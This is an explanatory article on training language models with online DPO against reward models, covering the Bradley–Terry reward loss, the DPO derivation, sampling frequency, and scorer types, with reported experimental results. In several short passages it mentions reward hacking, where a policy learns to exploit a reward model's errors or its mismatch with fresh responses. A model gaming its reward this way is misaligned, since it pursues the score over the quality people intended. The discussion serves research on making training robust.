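# Training language models from reward models alone, with responses sampled online

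## How human comparisons become a reward model

A language model first learns to write from a large body of text. Its developers then usually train it further to make its responses more useful to people. One way to do this is to train from reward models alone, with the developers supplying only prompts. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model gives each response a numerical score, and each update makes the high-scoring responses more probable relative to the low-scoring ones. Practitioners call this training *online* because the language model keeps writing new responses as training goes on. Nobody labels anything during this process. People or other AI systems compared pairs of responses beforehand, and the reward model was trained on those comparisons.

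The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns from people's choices between its outputs. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized RLHF in 2017 with Atari games and simulated robots, and researchers soon applied it to text summarization. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their recipe, which became standard, was to train the model to imitate human-written answers, train a reward model on human comparisons, then run reinforcement learning against the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed how to train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO spread once practitioners found that it needed surprisingly low learning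 rates, as Lambert recounts in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The original form of DPO learns from a fixed dataset. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, instead applied it to responses sampled from the model during training, with another language model as the judge. Other groups had already used a reward model as the judge.

### From comparisons to scores

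In this literature the language model in training is a *policy*, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Two responses sampled for the same prompt usually differ, and a person can say which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the user preferred that answer. Most people find such a choice much easier than writing an ideal answer. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to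 rank four to nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these choices to numbers. It gives every item a hidden positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a statement about rewards:

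$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the difference inside it is the *reward margin*. A margin of 0 gives the first response a 50% chance of being preferred, a margin of 1 gives it 73%, 2 gives it 88%, and 3 gives it 95%.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number where the old one predicted the next token. Its training data are preference pairs: a prompt, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices:

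$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

The reward model is trained by logistic regression on score differences. If it scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13. If it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, and the update moves the two scores strongly towards the correct order.

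Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a cross-validation experiment, their reward models predicted the choices of labellers from the training group with 72% accuracy and the choices of other labellers with 70%. The reward models therefore matched a person's choice nearly as often as another person would have, which is respectable but leaves many wrong or contestable labels in any large batch.

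The Bradley–Terry model also cannot represent some patterns of preference. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce that cycle, a limit that *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) takes as its starting point. One alternative is a pairwise model, which reads both responses together and outputs a preference probability without scoring either. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from the same base model on the same data. Their accuracy was similar on chat and safety comparisons, but on reasoning the pairwise model reached 94.7% and the Bradley–Terry model 86.4%. Single scores are still the usual choice because ranking any number of responses takes only one pass per response.

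### Scores have no common zero

The loss contains only differences between two responses to the same prompt. Add any quantity $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and it drops out:

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+f(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+f(x)\big] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Two reward models that differ by such an $f(x)$ fit the comparison data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. The constant $f(x)$ may be 5 for a question about cooking and −3 for a request for code.

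Suppose a reward model scores two recipes at 5 and 4, and two programs at −2 and −3. In both cases, the one-point difference implies a 73% preference for the first response. The scores do not imply that the worse recipe is better than the better program, although 4 is much larger than −2. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores are comparable only between items that the training comparisons connect, directly or through similar items. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so the offset it adds to all scores for a prompt is probably not random, but the loss does not constrain it.

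Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores before reinforcement learning so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. This fixes one constant for the whole dataset but leaves the offsets between prompts unchanged. Any method that compares raw scores across prompts, for instance by discarding every response below some cutoff, therefore relies on offsets that the human comparisons don't determine. Score differences between responses to the same prompt don't depend on these offsets.

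### The objective and its solution

Simply maximizing the score would be risky, because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it saw in training. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

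The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms under one expectation and divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

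$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a policy $\pi^*$ by reweighting the reference model, with a normalizing constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

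With this definition, the quantity to minimize for each prompt becomes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

If the reference model finds two responses equally likely, the optimal policy makes the better one more likely by a factor of $e^{\text{margin}/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ and a margin of 1, that factor is 2.7. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Guo and colleagues used for DPO, it is about 22,000. These are probabilities of whole responses, so over 100 tokens the larger factor amounts to a change of about 10% per token. The size of the margins thus determines how far the optimal policy moves from the reference model. Adding a prompt-dependent offset $f(x)$ to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because the same factor appears in the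 numerator and in $Z(x)$ and cancels.

The formula has little direct use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Ouyang and colleagues approached the optimum with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses and makes small, restricted updates. DPO avoids the sum in a different way.

### The implicit reward and the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues read the solution backwards. If every reward function has an optimal policy, one can start from the policy and recover the reward. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for $r$ gives

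$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The unknown $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. It is another offset of the kind that within-prompt comparisons remove. Subtracting the rewards of two responses to one prompt cancels it:

$$r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

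The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. Put it inside the logistic function, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for its parameters), and take the negative log-likelihood as before. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

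Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the reward-model loss with $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$ in place of the reward model's score. This quantity is the *implicit reward*, and the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the *implicit margin*. Suppose that with $\beta=0.1$ training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit margin is then 0.14, which gives a preference probability of only 53%, so making the loss small still requires a much larger change.

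The gradient shows what each pair contributes:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each gradient step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, scaled by a weight. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is one half. Once the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by 3, the weight has fallen to 0.05 and the pair has little effect on the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate. However, the loss constrains only the difference between the two implicit rewards, and Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities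 of both responses often fall, with the rejected one's falling further.

At the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective, the implicit margin of every pair equals its reward margin, so anyone with a reward model can compare the two during training. Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer* logs both.

### Online and on-policy

Writers on this subject often use "online" and "on-policy" interchangeably, but the terms have different meanings. *Humanline* (2025) explicitly shortens "online on-policy" to "online", following common usage. Training is *online* if new responses are collected and scored while it runs, and *offline* if it uses a set of responses and labels collected beforehand. A response is *on-policy* if it comes from the current policy, and *off-policy* if it comes from another model or an older version of the same one.

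Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, illustrate the difference between offline, online and on-policy training through $F$, the number of times they collect preference pairs during a run. Their summarization runs lasted 625 steps. With $F=1$, they collect all the pairs before the first step, so training is offline. With $F=2$, they collect a second batch about halfway through, from the policy at that point. This is online training, but most updates still use responses from a policy that has since changed. Training is on-policy throughout only with $F=625$, when they collect new pairs at every step.

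Offline data can start out almost on-policy, if the responses came from the reference model, and drift off-policy as the policy changes. Large training runs are often both online and off-policy. To keep their hardware busy, developers let some machines generate responses while others update the policy, so each response is a little out of date when it is used. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies runs in which the lag reaches 128 updates. The distinction matters in practice because most direct comparisons favour fresh samples.

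### What "no labelled preference pairs" means

"From reward models alone" describes only the stage that trains the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without any human labels for reinforcement learning, but they had already trained their reward model on human rankings of responses to 33,000 other prompts. Online DPO separates the two stages in the same way. Hugging Face's online DPO trainer takes prompts and a scorer, whereas offline DPO requires existing preference pairs.

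Training on a reward model alone still depends on the comparisons used to fit it, including the tastes and mistakes of whoever made them. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Many newer preference datasets contain no human choices. In UltraFeedback, for example, a strong language model rated the responses, and Lambert warns that such raters are known to favour long answers and text resembling their own. Dong and colleagues could not afford human labellers during training, so they fitted a reward model to a mixture of public comparison datasets and used it instead.

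Guo and colleagues point to a weakness that sampling fresh responses does not fix. The reward model was trained on responses from other or earlier models, but it must score a policy that keeps changing. The policy now trains on its own current responses, but the reward model's training data does not match them, and the policy can learn to exploit that mismatch.

In outline, with a frozen reference model and a frozen reward model $r$, the loop is:

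```
for each training step:
    draw a prompt x from the prompt set
    sample responses y1 and y2 from the current policy
    compute the scores r(x, y1) and r(x, y2)
    mark the higher-scoring response as chosen, the other as rejected
    update the policy with the gradient of the DPO loss on this pair
```

Guo and colleagues treat the sampled responses and their labels as fixed data at each step and compute the gradient only through the loss, which keeps the update as simple as in offline DPO.

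The fifth line discards the size of the margin between the two scores. If the higher score always wins, a margin of 0.1 and a margin of 5 produce the same label, so the policy can't learn the difference unless the loss takes the margin as an input. The derivation of DPO instead assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the lower-scoring response would win nearly half the time at a margin of 0.1.

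## Sampling responses from the model being trained

Each pass through the loop starts with a batch of prompts, which developers usually take from existing datasets. For their online runs, Guo and colleagues used only the prompts from three preference datasets, not the old responses. One contained Reddit posts to summarize, and Anthropic had built the other two to train helpful and harmless assistants. Dong and colleagues took 60,000 prompts from six public collections. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and went through them nearly 50 times. Repeating a prompt is less wasteful than repeating a labelled pair, because the policy generates new responses each time. The choice of prompts still matters. Guo and colleagues tested their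 models only on the kinds of prompts they had trained on, and list unfamiliar prompts as an open problem.

Developers then decide how many responses to draw for each prompt, how random to make them, and how often to update the copy of the policy that generates them.

### The number of responses and the temperature

A preference pair needs two responses, and Guo and colleagues drew exactly two. Drawing more makes it more likely that at least one is good. If the policy writes a certain kind of good answer 5% of the time, the chance of getting at least one is about 10% with two samples, 34% with eight and 56% with 16. Dong and colleagues drew eight or 16 (their paper gives both figures).

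Every extra response takes computing time, and the benefit levels off. Lanchantin and colleagues measured this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses and makes each one more or less likely depending on whether it scored above or below the group's average. Going from four responses per problem to eight raised accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems from 55.7% to 58.1%, but accuracy with 12 responses was 57.6%.

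*Temperature* controls how random the sampling is. If the policy gives a token probability $p$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If one token has a 90% chance and another 10%, a temperature of 0.7 changes this to 96% and 4%, and 1.5 changes it to 81% and 19%. Low temperatures produce many near-duplicates, and high ones produce mistakes that the policy would rarely make in normal use. Guo and colleagues sampled at 0.9. Dong and colleagues drew half of their responses at 1.0 and half at 0.7. Lanchantin and colleagues trained at 1.0 and tested at 0.6. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies DPO to models that write protein sequences, likewise sets the training temperature above the test temperature to get more varied samples. Only a temperature of 1 samples from the policy whose probabilities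 appear in the DPO loss, so other temperatures are slightly off-policy.

### How fixed data drifts away from the policy

If the responses in a preference dataset came from a model $\rho$ other than the starting policy, the data and the policy differ before the first update. Guo and colleagues call this the *initial* distribution shift. A *gradual* shift also occurs, because each update changes the policy while the dataset stays the same. Developers can reduce the initial shift by first fine-tuning the policy on the dataset's responses, as is usual with DPO, but the gradual shift still follows.

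To check that such gaps are real, Guo and colleagues had GPT-2 Large compute the probability of its own summaries and of summaries by a version of Google's PaLM 2. GPT-2 Large gave the PaLM 2 summaries much lower probabilities. The gradual shift can also be large. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic training run in which the ratio of the trained policy's probability for a response to the initial policy's averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion.

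The DPO loss changes the probabilities of the responses in the dataset. If the policy would almost never write either response in a pair, training on that pair corrects few of the mistakes the policy makes. Sampling the training responses from the current policy at every step removes both shifts. A frozen reward model still has a distribution shift, because it was trained on responses from $\rho$ but scores responses from the policy.

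### Online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues tested the value of fresh samples in early 2024, using a prompted language model as the labeller instead of a trained reward model. At each step, the model being trained, the smallest version of PaLM 2, wrote two responses to each of 128 prompts. A large version, PaLM 2-L, read each pair with written instructions on what makes a response good, and its preference became the label. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results because such models tend to favour a particular position. They then updated the small model with one DPO step.

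The policy's parameters also determine which responses it samples, and estimating the part of the gradient that comes from sampling would require the noisier methods of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues left that part out by placing a *stop-gradient* on sampling and labelling.

Human raters then compared the best online model with the best offline model on each task, and also scored responses from 1 to 5:

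| Task | Online DPO wins | Tie | Offline DPO wins | Mean quality, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

On summarization, with Google's Gemini Pro as the judge, offline DPO improved quickly at first, then dropped sharply around step 3,500. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the fixed dataset. Online DPO kept improving and overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 steps. It also produced longer responses, which raters often like, but it still scored higher among responses of similar length.

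In these comparisons, the labels differed as well as the responses. Offline DPO learned from human labels on old responses, and online DPO learned from PaLM 2-L's labels on new ones. The quality of the labeller mattered a great deal, and new responses did not make up for a weak labeller. With the smallest PaLM 2 as labeller, online DPO won 36% of its summarization comparisons with offline DPO, as judged by Gemini Pro. It won 47% with the next size up and 82% with PaLM 2-L.

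In another experiment, Guo and colleagues found that online DPO worked less well with a frozen reward model, trained on PaLM 2-L's labels, than with PaLM 2-L labelling the responses directly. The policy trained with the reward model beat one trained with reinforcement learning on the same reward model, but it won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained with direct labels. They attribute this gap to the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the changing policy. They did not test this by retraining the reward model on fresh responses, so it may simply have been a worse judge than PaLM 2-L from the start.

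### Sampling in rounds

Refreshing the policy at every step means switching constantly between generating, scoring and training. Dong and colleagues published a simpler recipe with three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the current policy writes all its responses in one go. A reward model ranks the responses to each prompt, and the best and worst form a preference pair. The recipe drops any pair whose two responses are identical. DPO then updates the policy, with the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout. Each round continues from the previous round's policy instead of restarting from the original model, which halved the training time without hurting performance.

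The recipe worked well on chat benchmarks, in which a strong language model compares the policy's answers with those of another model. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate corrected for answer length was 10.2% for the fine-tuned starting model, 22.5% with one-pass DPO and 31.3% with the three rounds. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, the scores were 5.6, 22.4 and 29.1. Meta's chat version of the same base model scored 22.9% and 20.6 on the two benchmarks. On tests of maths, coding and general knowledge, the three-round model scored about the same as the one-pass model.

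Here too, at least some of the gain on Arena-Hard may come from longer answers. The three-round model wrote much longer answers than the starting model, probably because the reward model scored long answers slightly higher. When Dong and colleagues subtracted a small length penalty from the reward, the average answer on Arena-Hard shrank by about 40%. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose to 38.1%, but the Arena-Hard score fell to 22.1, about the same as for one-pass DPO.

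### How often to refresh the sampling model

*Semi-online* training falls between updating at every step and updating once per round. The copy of the policy that generates responses receives the latest weights every $s$ steps, so $s=1$ is fully online training. Lanchantin and colleagues compared several values of $s$ using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored responses to chat prompts with a frozen reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and responses to maths problems with a program that checked the final answer.

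Theirs is a cleaner test of sampling than Guo and colleagues' comparison. The offline responses came from the starting policy, so there was no initial shift, and the same scorer labelled the responses in every condition. The chat results below use GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | Maths accuracy (Math500) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
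| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | not run | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

The gradual shift alone hurt performance substantially, as online DPO beat offline DPO by 23 points on AlpacaEval 2. But most of the benefit remained when the sampling model was a few steps out of date. On maths, even updating the sampling model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that fully online training may be unnecessary.

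With a reward model, the safe interval was shorter. Training with $s=100$ was too unstable to use. With $s=10$, the Arena-Hard score was 7 points below that of online training, although the two were within a point of each other under a different GPT-4 judge. The maths and chat runs also differed in other ways. The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts, so a 100-step interval covered all of them about three times before the sampling model changed. They also used a weaker KL penalty and a fixed reference model. Because of these differences, the runs don't show whether the reward model itself caused the instability.

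A longer interval is useful in practice because many machines can write and score all of its responses in parallel. Large asynchronous systems keep generating responses during training, which avoids synchronous training's wait for the slowest response in each batch. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that these systems must keep an additional copy of the model's weights for generation. *DORA* (2026) limits the lag between generation and training by requiring that the policy be at most $K$ versions newer than the one that wrote a response.

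The amount of lag that is harmful depends on the training method. In *GAC* (2026), which studies reasoning tasks, ordinary GRPO lost accuracy when its samples were 16 updates old and collapsed at 32. With a correction to the gradients, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on samples 16 updates old reached 53.7% accuracy, against 53.8% for synchronous training. With a different correction, used in *COPC* (2026), training remained stable on samples up to 64 updates old, and training steps ran about 1.7 times faster than those of synchronous PPO. These figures may not apply to DPO, because GRPO and PPO estimate a gradient that depends on which policy generated the samples, whereas the DPO loss can take pairs from any source.

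### How much of the gain comes from fresh samples

Online training usually adds a separate reward model as well as fresh samples, while offline DPO has only the implicit reward. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that the separate reward model explains much of the advantage of training in rounds.

The reward model used by Dong and colleagues may owe its advantage to extra data, since it had learned from a broad mixture of public datasets. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave both methods the same preference data. They labelled this data with a large "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement and also evaluated the results. They then fitted a smaller reward model to the labels, starting from the same 2.8-billion-parameter language model as the policy. In principle this smaller model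 could contain no information about preferences beyond what was in the data, yet DPO in three rounds still clearly beat offline DPO.

They attribute this to the explicit reward model generalizing better from the same labels. It reduces each response to one number through a final layer with few parameters. DPO expresses the same preferences through all the token probabilities, which gives it far more freedom to fit noise. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, DPO's implicit reward could memorize them, while the explicit reward model fit them no better than chance. The explicit model was also better at picking out the best and worst of several new responses.

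This suggested a cheaper method, which they call DP3O. It fits a reward model to the fixed dataset and uses it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response is really better. It then trains the policy on the old pairs, replacing the usual target of 1 with

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\hat p=0.6$, the target is 0.8. The policy generates no new responses at all.

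In the controlled experiment, offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3% after 0.92 hours of training, DP3O 68.0% after 1.55 hours, and three-round DPO 72.7% after 2.67 hours. DP3O closed about half of the gap between offline and three-round DPO without fresh samples. The remaining half could come from on-policy sampling, but three-round DPO also chose its pairs from eight candidates, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same scorer in every condition. Their results and this experiment together suggest that fresh samples and a separate reward model both help.

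Sampling new responses also hurt performance when the reward model was bad. With 45% of the preference labels flipped, offline DPO still reached a win rate of 38% and DP3O reached 40%. Three-round DPO fell from 19% after the first round to 11% after the third, because each round trained the policy on more of the reward model's wrong labels. The evidence still favours sampling when the reward model is good and there is enough computing power, but DP3O looks like the better choice for a small team with a fixed dataset and unreliable labels.

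### What the policy can't sample

A policy that trains only on its own responses can't learn directly from a response it never generates. Researchers describe this limit in terms of *coverage*, which measures how well the sampling policy's responses represent those of the target policy. When coverage is poor, the policy rarely samples the comparisons that would improve it most.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show mathematically why repeated sampling helps. Let $C$ be a number that grows as the starting policy's coverage gets worse, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error one is willing to accept. Leaving out constants and other factors, the number of preference pairs needed is

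$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy, in rounds: } C\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For an error of 0.1, these come to $100\,C$ and $2.3\,C$. An offline learner keeps sampling from the starting policy, so later pairs are no more informative than earlier ones. In on-policy training, each round brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch has better coverage.

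But both expressions contain $C$. Each on-policy batch must be large enough to overcome the starting policy's poor coverage, and in the worst case $C$ grows exponentially with the distance between that policy and the target. The proof also assumes a simplified type of policy and that labels follow the true Bradley–Terry probabilities. A biased reward model violates the second assumption, and the policy may then converge quickly on the wrong target. Kim and colleagues also propose choosing some of the pairs in advance to cover the possibilities evenly. In their theory, this removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds.

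Experiments on maths problems show how much the starting policy matters. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) drew eight responses per problem and ran one round of DPO on the model's own samples. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four tests rose from 56.7% to as much as 64.0%, while Llama 3.1-8B's rose from 25.4% to at most 26.5%. With a stronger maths model and six rounds, they came close to published reinforcement-learning results, averaging 48.2% against 48.8% for one system that used 32 high-end GPUs. They used a single GPU, but in those rounds they judged responses by checking the final answers rather than using a reward model.

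For a weak starting model, examples from other sources may be more useful than its own responses. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between making new behaviour reachable and improving behaviour the model can already produce. Responses from people or stronger models can do the first. On-policy training mostly does the second, although strong guidance during sampling can sometimes lead a model to solutions it would otherwise rarely find.

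Even when the model can produce good responses, a pair is useful only if its two responses differ. If they are identical, the upward and downward pushes in the DPO gradient cancel. If they share their first 50 tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel, and only the rest of each response contributes. A similar problem arises when all the responses to a prompt are equally good or bad. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, the policy sometimes solved a problem in every attempt or in none, so there was no correct response to pair with an incorrect one. In training that mixed maths with chat, this happened with about half of the maths prompts in each batch, and training skipped them. A reward model almost always gives two different responses slightly different scores, so prompts are rarely skipped, but when the scores are nearly tied, the label may be mostly noise.

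Training tends to make this worse because it concentrates probability on responses that have already scored well. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the *entropy* of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. Entropy fell steeply on maths in all the online and semi-online runs. It fell less with the reward model, perhaps because that model's scores distinguish between degrees of quality. The researchers tried adding a reward for high entropy to the training objective, but could not keep the entropy stable.

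Other developers have varied the sampler instead. Dong and colleagues report that Anthropic drew responses from versions of its model saved at different points in training, and that Meta varied the temperature for Llama 2. They say that, in theory, the second response should come from a policy that explores where the reward is most uncertain. Nobody has an exact way to compute that uncertainty for a large language model, so Dong and colleagues instead mixed temperatures and chose from many candidates.

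## Scoring the responses with a reward model

After the policy writes its responses to a prompt, a scorer takes as input the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and one or more complete responses. Depending on its design, it returns a number, a probability, a choice or a set of yes-or-no verdicts. The basic loop needs only a ranking, because it marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Methods that use the reward margin also need a measure of how much better the chosen response is.

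### Four kinds of scorer

The standard reward model has a *scalar head*, a last layer that outputs a single score. The model reads each response separately and generates no text, so scoring takes little compute. *BaseReward* (2025), which presents a scalar model for images and text, contrasts the speed of such models with the much greater compute needed by models that write a critique first. Subtracting one response's score from another's gives a margin, and training with the Bradley–Terry loss has already fitted such margins to people's choices.

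A *pairwise preference model* returns either a choice between two responses or the probability $p$ that the first is better. Taking $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ converts the probability into a margin, so 88% becomes a margin of 2. These margins may not add up. The model could put A 2 points above B and B 2 points above C, but A only 1 point above C.

Comparing every pair of responses also takes much more compute as the number of responses grows. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 responses to each of 32 prompts at every training step. Its scalar reward model needs 512 calls per step. Comparing every pair of responses to the same prompt would take 3,840 calls, or 7,680 to check each pair in both orders.

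A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model with written instructions on what to look for. It needs no preference data of its own. Developers can ask it to rate each response separately, compare two responses, or pick the best of several in one call. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both rating each response from 1 to 10 and picking the best of four. The judges often gave several responses the same rating, which leaves many pairs with a margin of zero. Each call takes longer if the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Developers call such a model a *generative reward model*, especially if they have trained it further on preference labels.

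Judges and scalar models have different strengths. In results Malik and colleagues published in mid-2025, the best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. Gemini was 12 points better on maths, and the scalar model was 18 points better at rejecting off-topic answers.

A judge can also use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for the task by a person or a language model. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives a typical scoring rule. The judge decides separately whether the response meets each of $K$ criteria, each of which has a fixed weight. The score is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total weight of all $K$ criteria.

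If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the first two scores 0.83, and one that meets the first and third scores 0.67. Two responses that meet the same criteria tie, however much they differ otherwise. Since scores run from 0 to 1, the margin between two responses cannot exceed 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference, even though one response meets every criterion and the other meets none. Rubric margins therefore need rescaling before they can be used in a loss in the same way as margins from a scalar reward model.

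| Scorer | Output | Calls to rank $n$ responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | One number per response | $n$ | Yes |
| Pairwise model | Choice or probability | $n(n-1)/2$, doubled to check both orders | Only if it returns a probability |
| Judge that rates | Rating per response | $n$ | Coarse, with many ties |
| Judge that compares | Choice | $n(n-1)/2$ for pairs, or one call to find only the best | Usually only an order |
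| Judge with a rubric | Weighted share of criteria met | $n$, or $nK$ with one call per criterion, plus any calls to write the rubric | Coarse, and needs rescaling |

### What recent open models use

When a program can check the answer, developers usually use one instead of a reward model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, a program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. Baldo and colleagues describe answer checks in maths and unit tests in code as the current standard. Programs cannot score short stories or counselling sessions in this way.

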